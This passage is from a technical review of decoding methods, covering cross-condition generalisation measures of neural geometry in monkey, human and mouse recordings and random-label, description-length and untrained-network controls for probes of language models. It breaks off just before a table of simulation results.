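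*Shattering dimensionality* is ordinary decoding accuracy, measured on held-out trials from all conditions and averaged over every dichotomy. Despite the name, it is an accuracy, not a number of dimensions. A high value means a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups in almost any way.

### Four conditions in three arrangements

Let $a$ be 1 in one context and −1 in the other, and let $b$ be 1 for rewarded trials and −1 for unrewarded ones. If two neurons carry $a$ and $b$ without noise, the four conditions form a square. A context decoder trained on rewarded trials has to separate (1, 1) from (−1, 1), so it puts all its weight on the first neuron. It then also classifies (1, −1) and (−1, −1) correctly. But as in the earlier two-variable example, no linear decoder can separate the conditions where $a$ and $b$ match from those where they differ.

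Now suppose that there are four neurons and each fires in just one condition. The activation vectors are "one-hot", with a single 1 and three zeros:

- $e_1$: context 1, rewarded
- $e_2$: context 2, rewarded
- $e_3$: context 1, unrewarded
- $e_4$: context 2, unrewarded

Every dichotomy is decodable, because the experimenter can set each neuron's weight to the label of its condition. But a context decoder trained on $e_1$ and $e_2$ has weights $e_1-e_2$, so it outputs 0 for both $e_3$ and $e_4$, and its accuracy on them is at chance.

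Intermediate arrangements can have both advantages. One example adds a third neuron to the square, carrying $\delta ab$, where $\delta$ sets its strength. This neuron makes the last dichotomy decodable. A context decoder trained on rewarded trials has weights proportional to (1, 0, $\delta$), and its output on unrewarded trials is $a(1-\delta^2)$, so it generalises perfectly when $\delta<1$. At $\delta=1$ the output is zero and the four points are equally far apart, like the one-hot points. When $\delta>1$ the decoder gets every unrewarded trial wrong.

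| | Square | One-hot | Square with $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGP for context | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Parallelism score for context | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shattering dimensionality | 83% | 100% | 100% |

(The 83% counts the undecodable dichotomy of the square as 50%.)

A linear decoder with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) reads context from the one-hot population in all four conditions. A downstream neuron could learn these weights from experience of every condition. High CCGP means that experience of only some conditions is enough.

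### Monkeys tracking a hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues applied these measures to two monkeys that had learned a task with four abstract images. For each image, the monkey had to either release a button or keep holding it, and a correct response earned juice for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning, which reversed the correct action for all four images and changed the reward for two. Nothing on the screen distinguished the contexts in the trials the team analysed.

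After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. But they then performed above chance on the other images, even the first time each one appeared in the new context. They had inferred that the whole set of rules had changed.

The team recorded from the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Context, value (reward or no reward) and action define eight conditions. The first analysis covered 900 milliseconds around the start of a trial, before the image could affect the neurons, so its variables describe the previous trial. The second covered the next 900 milliseconds.

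| | Hippocampus | DLPFC | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Shattering dimensionality, before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Clearly high CCGP, before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| Shattering dimensionality, after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Clearly high CCGP, after the image | context, value, action | value, action | value, action |

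Decoding accuracy did not predict CCGP. Context could be decoded with about 90% accuracy from both the ACC before the image and the DLPFC after it, but CCGP was about 80% in the ACC and at chance in the DLPFC. Ordinary cross-validation alone would not have revealed this difference.

To define chance performance, the team needed a null model in which information is present but not usefully arranged. Shuffled labels don't provide this. Suppose the training and test conditions are tight clusters at random places. Both test clusters can land on the correct side of the decoder's boundary by luck up to a quarter of the time, giving an accuracy near 100%. Decoders trained on shuffled labels would stay near 50%, so the lucky result would look highly significant.

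Bernardi and colleagues moved the centre of each condition's cluster to a random location, then rescaled the centres to preserve the total variance between conditions. They kept the shape of the trial-to-trial noise, except that they shuffled the neurons separately for each condition. Variables typically remain decodable in this *geometric random model*, but the positions of conditions that share a context are unrelated. A cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) above the model's range is evidence of structure that random placement would rarely produce.

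A second model, at the opposite extreme, placed the eight conditions at the corners of a box, the three-dimensional version of the square, with sides chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP of context, value and action. In 100 runs for each area, its shattering dimensionality never reached the measured value. The recorded geometry was therefore more like the square with an added third neuron, in which some structure generalises and the rest makes additional dichotomies decodable.

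The team also trained an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. In the second hidden layer, all 35 dichotomies were decodable, with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two trained ones had CCGP outside the range of the random model. This is a useful check on the method because the trained variables could be distinguished from the others by their CCGP but not by decoding accuracy. In a network that learned a version of the monkeys' task by reinforcement, context also acquired this format, but only in some training runs.

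The evidence linking format to the monkeys' behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made errors, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the DLPFC and 0.065 in the ACC. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, nearly as much as CCGP in the two prefrontal areas. These drops were not significant, but their standard deviations were about three times as large as those for CCGP. The comparison therefore doesn't show that errors affect the format of context information more than its presence.

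### How learning changes the format

The monkeys had finished their training before the recordings began, so the experiment could not show how the format arises. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) studied a similar task in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Courellis's doctoral thesis (2025) gives the details. The 17 patients pressed left or right in response to images, and all the correct responses reversed whenever a hidden context changed. The team compared sessions in which patients inferred the new rules after one mistake with sessions in which they did not.

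Of the six brain areas recorded, only the hippocampus came to represent two variables at once with high CCGP: context and a grouping of the images by shared response. Neither variable had CCGP above chance in sessions without inference. But context was not decodable as a dichotomy in those sessions, so the result reflects a change in both the presence of context information and its format.

A separate analysis of pairs of images isolates format better. Hippocampal decoders distinguished the images about equally well with and without inference (76% and 73%, not significantly different). But decoders trained in one context generalised better to the other when patients made the inference, though the evidence for this change was modest ($p$ = 0.04). *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* similarly reports that decoding of an object's shape did not improve with learning,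 but the decoder's generalisation to a different set of stimuli did.

Some patients began to infer the context only after the experimenters explained the task during a break of about four minutes. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's summary for a general audience, reports that this instruction led to the same kind of hippocampal geometry as learning by trial and error.

Decoders can also generalise in reverse. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder learned to tell whether participants' own position was on the left or right of a screen. When the researchers applied it to the positions of prey, it was 73% accurate for the prey that participants chose and 32% for the prey they did not. An accuracy reliably below 50% means that the activity encodes the information along the same axis but in the opposite direction. The researchers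 compared both accuracies with results from shuffled labels. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* made the same kind of comparison in a different cross-condition test. This comparison can show that the two codes are not at right angles, but randomly placed conditions would often pass it too.

In most of these studies, the held-out conditions were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that their monkeys had experienced every condition many times, and they assume that generalisation by a decoder is a good proxy for generalisation to truly new situations. *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* tested people on new combinations. Participants learned what new kinds of item were worth in a few settings, then judged the items in other settings without feedback. The scanned participants were right 96% of the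 time from the first trial. Their behaviour showed that they had generalised, but the neural evidence came from functional MRI, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about format.

### When pooling creates generalisation

Brain-imaging researchers call a test on held-out conditions *cross-classification*. They often take above-chance accuracy as evidence that a code is *invariant*, meaning that the neurons represent one property the same way when another changes. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, argue that accuracy can be above chance even when the neural code is far from invariant.

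Suppose that, in the one-hot population, one voxel pools the two neurons for context 1 and another pools the two for context 2. Both conditions of context 1 then produce the voxel pattern (1, 0), and both conditions of context 2 produce (0, 1). A context decoder trained on rewarded trials generalises perfectly, although no neuron fires in more than one condition. CCGP rises from 50% to 100% because pooling four neurons into two voxels is not invertible. Pooling can only remove differences between patterns, so the error cannot run the other way and make identical patterns look different.

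Soto and Narasiwodeyar tested this in the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond only to edges of a certain orientation at a certain position. They scanned five people who viewed striped patterns in four orientations and four positions. In all five people, a decoder trained to tell two positions apart at one orientation was extremely accurate at every other orientation. By the usual reasoning, this would mean that V1 represents position independently of orientation. Orientation decoding generalized less often across positions, succeeding at other positions in two of the eight analyses where it worked at the training position.

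The difference fits the anatomy of V1. Voxels are too coarse to resolve orientation columns, but preferred position changes gradually enough across V1 to be measured at voxel resolution.

To find out how common false invariance might be, Soto and Narasiwodeyar counted the ways of pooling neurons that would produce it exactly. With ten types of neuron in each of two contexts, a voxel has 20 pooling weights. Four stimuli impose four equations on these weights, which leaves 16 free dimensions. This doesn't support their conclusion that most ways of pooling would produce false invariance, because a 16-dimensional subspace has no volume in a 20-dimensional space, just as a plane has none in a room. Randomly chosen weights would therefore almost never satisfy the equations exactly.

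Their simulation of approximate invariance is better evidence. They gave each context its own group of neurons, with similar tuning in both groups, and varied how much the voxels' weights differed between the two groups. Cross-classification wrongly indicated invariance almost every time when the differences were small, and still did so about 30% of the time when the random differences were five times the average weight.

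They recommend adding a test that can provide evidence *against* invariance. The simpler option checks whether accuracy drops when the condition changes. The other is the *decoding separability test*, which *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* describes. It compares the full distribution of the decoder's output before thresholding, so it can detect a shift that doesn't change any classifications. They interpret the results jointly:

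| | Cross-classification fails | Cross-classification succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence against invariance | Inconclusive | Probably closer to invariant |
| Evidence against invariance | Probably closer to condition-specific | Inconclusive |

For position in V1, accuracy never dropped significantly, but the separability test found a shift in 17 of 20 analyses. Adding the separability test therefore changes the conclusion from wrong to inconclusive. The method still depends on statistical power, because a study with too little data will often miss a failure of invariance. In one simulation, the accuracy test lost power faster than cross-classification as noise increased, and the combination of tests then often gave the wrong answer.

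Researchers who use CCGP can reply that the objection concerns measurements that pool many cells, such as functional MRI and scalp recordings. Bernardi and colleagues and Courellis and colleagues recorded single neurons, which removes the main problem, but missing a neuron can still distort CCGP. If an electrode missed the third neuron in the example with $\delta=1$, the remaining two would form a perfect square, and CCGP would rise from 50% to 100%. This is less likely with hundreds of neurons that each carry a mixture of variables.

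Another reply is that invariance is the wrong standard. Courellis argues that it is too restrictive to define abstraction as activity that stays the same regardless of other details, because such codes are rare in the brain. In the square, activity differs between rewarded and unrewarded trials, yet a context decoder trained on one generalises perfectly to the other. CCGP supports the claim that a readout learned in some conditions works in others, which is a weaker claim than invariance. On this view, the V1 result correctly describes voxels and is wrong only when extended to neurons.

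Invariance is easier to test in individual neurons. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* tested it with two stories about the same person or place. During learning, 97% of the neurons that had responded to the person or place did not change their response between the stories.

### Format without special axes

Bernardi and colleagues point out that rotating the activity leaves CCGP unchanged for a linear decoder, so high CCGP does not show that any neurons or axes are special. A population with one neuron for context and one for value has the same CCGP as a rotated version in which both neurons mix the two. In their recordings, neurons that responded to a single variable were rare, and the abstract format did not depend on them in particular. In the human hippocampus, context kept its abstract format when the analysis excluded the neurons that individually responded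 to it.

Exact parallelism survives every invertible linear map, not just rotations. If the difference between contexts is the same on rewarded and unrewarded trials, then for any matrix $A$

$$f(e_1)-f(e_2)=f(e_3)-f(e_4)\ \Rightarrow\ Af(e_1)-Af(e_2)=Af(e_3)-Af(e_4)$$

where $e_1$ to $e_4$ now stand for the four conditions. The parallelism score therefore remains 1.

CCGP itself can change, for the same reason that ridge regression can. Take the earlier population whose neurons carry $a+b$ and $b$. On rewarded trials, the two contexts produce (2, 1) and (0, 1), and a decoder that puts its boundary halfway between them classifies a trial by whether the first neuron exceeds 1. On unrewarded trials, that neuron's activity is 0 or −2, so the decoder assigns both contexts to the same class and scores 50%. The weights (1, −1) would have worked in all four conditions, but the rewarded trials alone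 do not reveal them. A low CCGP can therefore result from stretched coordinates as well as from unrelated codes. (With enough noisy trials, least squares avoids this problem if the map transforms the noise along with the signal.)

Evidence about whether coding axes align with individual neurons has to come from the responses of those neurons. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) reports that separate neurons encode the content of an experience and its context, based on 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. A population in which every neuron mixed content and context could have had the same CCGP.

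CCGP also does not show that the brain uses the format it reveals. Bernardi and colleagues note that a monkey could solve their task with a large look-up table of trial sequences and no abstract representation of context. Researchers can add evidence of use by damaging the region. Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, did this with mice that chose between two levers. One lever gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities swapped without warning.

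The team used the activity of 592 neurons in three mice to decode which lever was currently better. They trained the decoder on one type of trial from each context and tested it on the others. In some versions, the training trials from the two contexts also differed in which lever the mouse pressed, so a decoder that relied on the press would have labelled the held-out trials backwards. Accuracy was still well above chance.

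In other mice, the team destroyed excitatory neurons in the same part of the hippocampus. These mice became worse at inferring the context, while their other strategies remained largely intact, so the region is necessary for normal inference. But the damage also removed information about the mouse's choice and the expected reward, along with everything else those cells did. To show that mice need the abstract format, as the paper's title claims, researchers would have to change activity along the decoded direction and leave all other activity unchanged.

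## Random-label controls for decoders of artificial networks

Researchers who probe language models usually have so many examples that a probe is unlikely to beat chance by luck. They worry more that the probe learns the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the network's activations. A model's activations for the word "dog" almost always identify the word, so a probe trained to recognise nouns can memorise that "dog" is a noun and then score well on new sentences that reuse it, even if the model has not organised words by grammatical category.

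Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They keep the sentences and activations but give each distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws the label "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sets counts as an adverb. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and recalling its label. They call this a control task, and define

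$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

### Linear and more flexible probes

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector reflecting the sentence around it. In one task, the probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the other, it found the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". The control task for dependencies randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

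| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Dependencies: real | Dependencies: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependencies) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |

(A bilinear probe scores pairs of words. The restricted probe had only 10 hidden units for tags, and a penalty on large weights for dependencies.)

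For tags, adding a hidden layer raised real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6, so the extra flexibility helped the probe far more with memorising words than with reading grammar. For dependencies, the hidden layer also improved real accuracy by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs and units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

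A linear probe can also memorise, since it got 71% of the random tags right. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 study of how language models count letters, argues that it needs no control task, partly because its probe is a single linear layer. Hewitt and Liang's result shows that linearity alone is a weak safeguard. Testing the probe on words that never occurred in training is a more direct check for memorisation.

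### Why the random labels must stay fixed

A control task resembles the permutation test that neuroscientists use, but it measures something different. In a permutation test, the experimenter shuffles tags one occurrence at a time. If "dog" occurs 100 times in the training set and 10 times in the test set, the 100 training tags are a random mixture that doesn't help a probe predict the other 10. A probe could memorise the whole training set and still do no better on the test set than guessing the most common tag. Its test accuracy therefore measures chance performance, however flexible the probe is.

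With fixed labels, what the probe memorises remains correct in the test set. The best strategy is a look-up table that returns the memorised label for a known word and the most common label for a new one. If a fraction $u$ of the test words never occurred in training, and the most common label has frequency $m$ among them, the table's accuracy is

$$1-u(1-m)$$

With $u$ = 3% and $m$ = 13%, that is 97.4%. Control accuracy can fall anywhere between chance and nearly 100%, depending on how well the probe memorises. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is to reassign whole photographs to new classes, which also gives each stimulus a single label.

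Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If the network had one unit for each word, a linear probe could match the look-up table, just as a decoder can learn any grouping of conditions from a one-hot population. If the activations didn't distinguish words, no probe could beat chance. Control accuracy is therefore similar to what Bernardi and colleagues call shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy over all groupings of the conditions. They treat it as a property of the neurons, whereas Hewitt and Liang use control accuracy mainly to judge the probe.

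Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. That is plausible, but probes were more selective on the second layer only because their control accuracy was 6 points lower there. Probes can therefore be more selective on one layer than another because it contains less information about word identity, even if it contains no more about grammar.

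*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that uses prompts. The probe scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on real tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison. Because other tests in the study pointed to the opposite conclusion, the paper questions whether success on random labels can be credited to the probe alone.

### Two alternatives from 2020

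Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to restricting probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag $T$ and an activation vector $R$. Any probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here $H_q$ is the probe's cross-entropy, which is low when the probe gives the correct tags high probability. Better predictions bring the bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning a language involves memorising words.

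They accept an awkward consequence of their argument. If every word in every sentence gets a unique vector, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so that information is certain to be present.

They propose comparing a model's activations with a baseline that encodes the word but not its context. In eleven languages, they compared BERT, another language model, with fastText, a standard set of context-free word vectors. BERT contained more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the languages. It contained more about dependency labels in all eleven, but the advantage was at most 12% of the labels' entropy.

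Pimentel and colleagues concede that a network may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous measure of this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which claim a probe should test. A flexible probe is suited to testing whether information is present, while selectivity is more relevant to the format of that information. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concluded that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent for choosing a probe.

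Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a measure of how easily a probe can extract information. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, they proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the data without using the activations.
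2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. Tags that the probe predicts confidently and correctly cost very few bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every tag.

The total number of bits is small if the probe can learn the task from a few examples. A probe can learn real tags from patterns that many words share, but it must learn random tags one word at a time. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, only 5.6 points lower, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to send (515 kilobits, compared with 96).

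The two measures can disagree about which task is easier. On the word vectors that ELMo computes before using context, the same probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%), so its selectivity was negative. But the description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed little across ten probe designs, while accuracy changed much more.

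### Random labels that cannot carry over

Researchers still use control tasks, but they often don't mention that the tasks measure memorisation only if the same inputs recur in the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs and omits this condition.

As a control, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual test one fixed random answer from A to D, and attributed any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. But cross-validation tested the probe on questions it had not seen in training, where memorised answers don't help, so even a very flexible probe should score about 25%. The control is therefore a shuffled-label test. This doesn't undermine the main result, because memorising questions couldn't have raised the probe's score on the real answers either. That score was more than 25 points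 above the control's at the position where the model produces its answer.

A similar design revealed a different kind of error in work on function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, the vectors steered the model successfully, but the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, could not read the correct answer. Nadaf then trained a more flexible probe with a hidden layer. The probe passed if it ranked the correct word among its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat a probe trained on random labels by at least 5 percentage points.

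This requirement removed six false positives, one for each model, on a task that asks for an object's typical colour. The probes scored 82–88% on the real colours, but the control probes scored 88–99%. None of the test objects had appeared in training, so the probes could not have memorised their colours. A probe gets ten guesses and there are about eight colours, so it can succeed almost every time by listing the common colours regardless of the object.

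The same design makes it hard to conclude that the activations lack colour information. In three of the six models, the control scored above 95%, so even a perfect probe could not have beaten it by the required 5 points. Nadaf reports that five combinations of task and model remained steerable even though every decoder failed on them, and three of these involve the colour task. Counting only the probe's top guess would have been a fairer test. The evidence is stronger for information that the flexible probe did find. In one version of Gemma 2, it identified a word's first letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

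Selectivity can also be misleadingly high or low, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) found in two Pythia language models at 19 points in their training. Selectivity was negative throughout for two properties of sentence structure, dependency length (the distance between a word and the word it depends on) and dependency depth (the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence). Both depend heavily on context, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, which a probe can easily read from the activations. The random labels were therefore easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose during training, so the negative values do not mean that the models learned nothing about either property.

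In the same study, selectivity was too high for probes that predicted how common a word or short sequence of words is. None of the test sequences had appeared in training, so the control probes could not use memorized labels. They did worse than always predicting the average, which made their $R^2$, the share of variance explained, negative. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the score on the real labels. A selectivity value is therefore hard to interpret without both scores.

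### Position and surface clues

A probe may also rely on something simpler than word identity, such as a word's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas had to rule this out for their probes, which predict whether a copied reasoning state will lead to the right answer. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by estimating a state's position.

They used two controls. One gives every state at a given position the same random label, to test how well a probe can memorise positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual states. They measured AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

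| Average AUC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

All 50 probes beat the within-position control, though one by only 0.04, so position alone can't explain the results. Other differences between states at the same position, such as how hard the question is, could explain them, because shuffling also breaks the link between those differences and the labels.

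*Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between inputs, much as neuroscientists swap recording sessions. This preserves any pattern in how labels change along a sequence. In a task that requires tracking whether a running count is odd or even, control accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from position alone, while probes trained on the correct labels scored almost 100%.

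If the suspected shortcut is visible in the input, researchers can train a classifier on it directly. Wang and colleagues used a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer would give 67% accuracy, and guessing from only the last word before the verb gave 85%. The probe reached 93%, so only about 8 points of its accuracy required more than that word.

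*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses a control when testing for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to evaluate it. A probe that separates suspect questions from unseen ones might detect familiarity, or it might detect differences in topic or style. Braun cites earlier work in which classifiers with no access to the model separated such sets well because the texts came from different periods. The control therefore combines a random-label task with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets.

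To correct for surface differences, Braun estimated how much they alone would change the probe's accuracy from layer to layer. When Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits of the data, it varied more than the shuffled-label results used to judge significance. Accounting for this variation raised the only significant $p$-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination in any of the models, including some that researchers had contaminated on purpose, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean.

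### What high selectivity means for the network

When inputs recur in the test set, a linear probe's high selectivity is good evidence about format, because it shows that the real labels are easier to read from the activations than arbitrary labels for the same words. It provides no evidence about which axes are special, because changing the basis does not change an unpenalised linear probe's score on either set of labels.

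Beating a random-label control also does not establish that the network uses the decoded information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about successful decoding in general. In the smaller Pythia model, predictions were closest to simple word frequencies at step 256 of 143,000 and then moved away from them, but Wang and colleagues found that how common each word was remained highly decodable long afterward. The model may still have used word frequency in some other way, but the probe could not show whether it did.

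Random labels can also provide a control when researchers change a network's activations to test whether it uses the decoded information. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's activations along the direction of a trained probe to see whether its judgments of blame changed. For comparison, they shifted the activations by the same amount along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

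## Untrained networks and changed inputs as controls for artificial networks

A probe trained on the true labels can outperform one trained on shuffled labels even when the network itself is untrained. Suppose an untrained language model processes film reviews, and a linear probe uses the average of each review's activation vectors to predict whether the review is positive. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so the average depends on which words the review contains. Words such as "terrible" are more common in negative reviews, and the probe can learn the activity associated with them. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between words and sentiment, so probes trained on shuffled labels do worse. The difference shows only that the activations carry information about the input, which is true of almost any network.

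An untrained-network control repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Researchers can then credit training only with the trained network's advantage over the random one.

### Why random features are so readable

A random layer can make a variable linearly decodable even when no linear decoder could read it from the input. In the earlier example with $a$ and $b$, no weighted sum could show whether the two variables match. Suppose instead that they feed into two ReLU units, one receiving $a+b$ and the other $-a-b$. When $a$ and $b$ match, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0. When they differ, both output 0, so the sum of the two outputs shows whether the variables match. A few dozen units with random weights would almost always work too.

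Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that with enough random features, a linear decoder can read almost any sufficiently smooth variable to any desired accuracy. Their proof expresses the variable as an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A layer with $d$ random features is a sample of these, and the mean squared error of the sample average shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. Less smooth variables need larger coefficients and therefore more features. The result guarantees that good decoder weights exist, but an experimenter still needs enough data to find them.

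### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the salmon scan described earlier, uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialised BERT to demonstrate the problem. A simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Some principal components of the activations also correlated with sentiment at $p$ < 0.05, but only because the analysis deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. Such a correction would not rule out effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

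The paper therefore proposes a test that works like the permutation test described earlier, except that the researcher refits the probe to networks with random weights instead of to shuffled labels. The paper applied it to three tasks with 100 random networks each:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
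| Parts of speech, BERT | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160m | Far better, even from the word embeddings | Significantly better by the final layers |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences may have missed a real difference. For parts of speech, a random network is a strong baseline because a word's identity largely determines its category.

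In the third task, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. A probe on these embeddings predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The control therefore measures what training the later layers adds, not the full effect of training. By the final layers, the improvement in $R^2$ over the random networks was slight, but it amounted to about 25 standard deviations, partly because the random networks' scores varied so little.

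Other null models suit other claims:

| What the researcher randomises or replaces | What an advantage over it supports |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training made the variable easier to decode |
| The weights of some layers | What those layers learned contributes |
| The final model, replaced by a partly trained one | Later training contributes |
| The labels | The activity carries information about the variable |
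| The axes, by a random rotation | The original axes are special |

Rotation is a useless null for testing a least-squares or ridge probe, because the probe scores the same after any rotation. Every rotated copy would tie with the original, and $p$ would always be 1. Rotation is suitable for testing statistics that depend on the axes, such as the neuron-matching scores described earlier.

### When several explanations fit

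Several incompatible explanations can remain even after a network passes all these tests. *The Dead Salmons* traces this to two causes. The main one for probes is *underspecification*, where many predictive models fit the same data equally well. The choice of basis is a simple example, since a decoder can be equally accurate in every basis. Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they allow, for instance by limiting a probe's flexibility.

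The main problem with experiments that intervene on a network is *overdetermination*, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose components A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. Setting B to 0 doesn't change the output, which suggests that A alone explains it. Setting A to 0 instead suggests the same about B. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally small. Researchers can learn more by setting one component to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes whichever component they choose, so both belong in the explanation. In a large network, however, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations.

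### Linear world models and kernel machines

Even when training clearly improves decoding, the decoded variables may account for only a small part of the network's activity. Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two extremes. Let $z$ be the variables that generate an image, such as the positions of objects, and $f$ the activation vector. In a *linear world model*,

$$f = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is a matrix, $\mu$ is a constant and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is small and uncorrelated with $z$. In a *kernel machine*, a linear decoder can still recover $z$, but most of the variation in $f$ lies in other directions. With two variables, the activation vectors of a linear world model lie close to a flat sheet, while those of a kernel machine can lie on a strongly curved surface that looks flat only along the directions the decoder uses.

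Ordinary ("forward") decoding succeeds in both cases, so Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further diagnostics.

**Reverse predictivity** is the share of the activity's variance that a linear model can predict from the variables:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{\langle\lVert f-\hat f(z)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle\lVert f-\langle f\rangle\rVert^2\rangle}$$

Here $\hat f(z)$ is the best linear prediction of $f$ from $z$. For example, suppose two neurons each carry a different variable with variance 1, and eight others carry unrelated signals with variance 2. The forward $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is 2/18, or 0.11. Two variables can explain at most as much variance as the two largest principal components, which here is 4/18, or 0.22, so these variables explain half of that maximum.

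**Spectral concentration** measures whether the variables occupy the directions in which activity varies most. The researcher takes as many leading principal components as there are independent variables, rescales them to equal variance, and calculates the average share of their variance that a linear function of the variables explains. In the ten-neuron example, the leading components contain only signals unrelated to the variables, so the score is 0.

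**Transfer** is accuracy on a held-out condition, as in CCGP. Here the held-out condition is a second visual style.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics in a simulation with two known variables. They passed the variables through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network, which either kept its random weights or learned to report the variables. At a width of 1,024 units, the results were:

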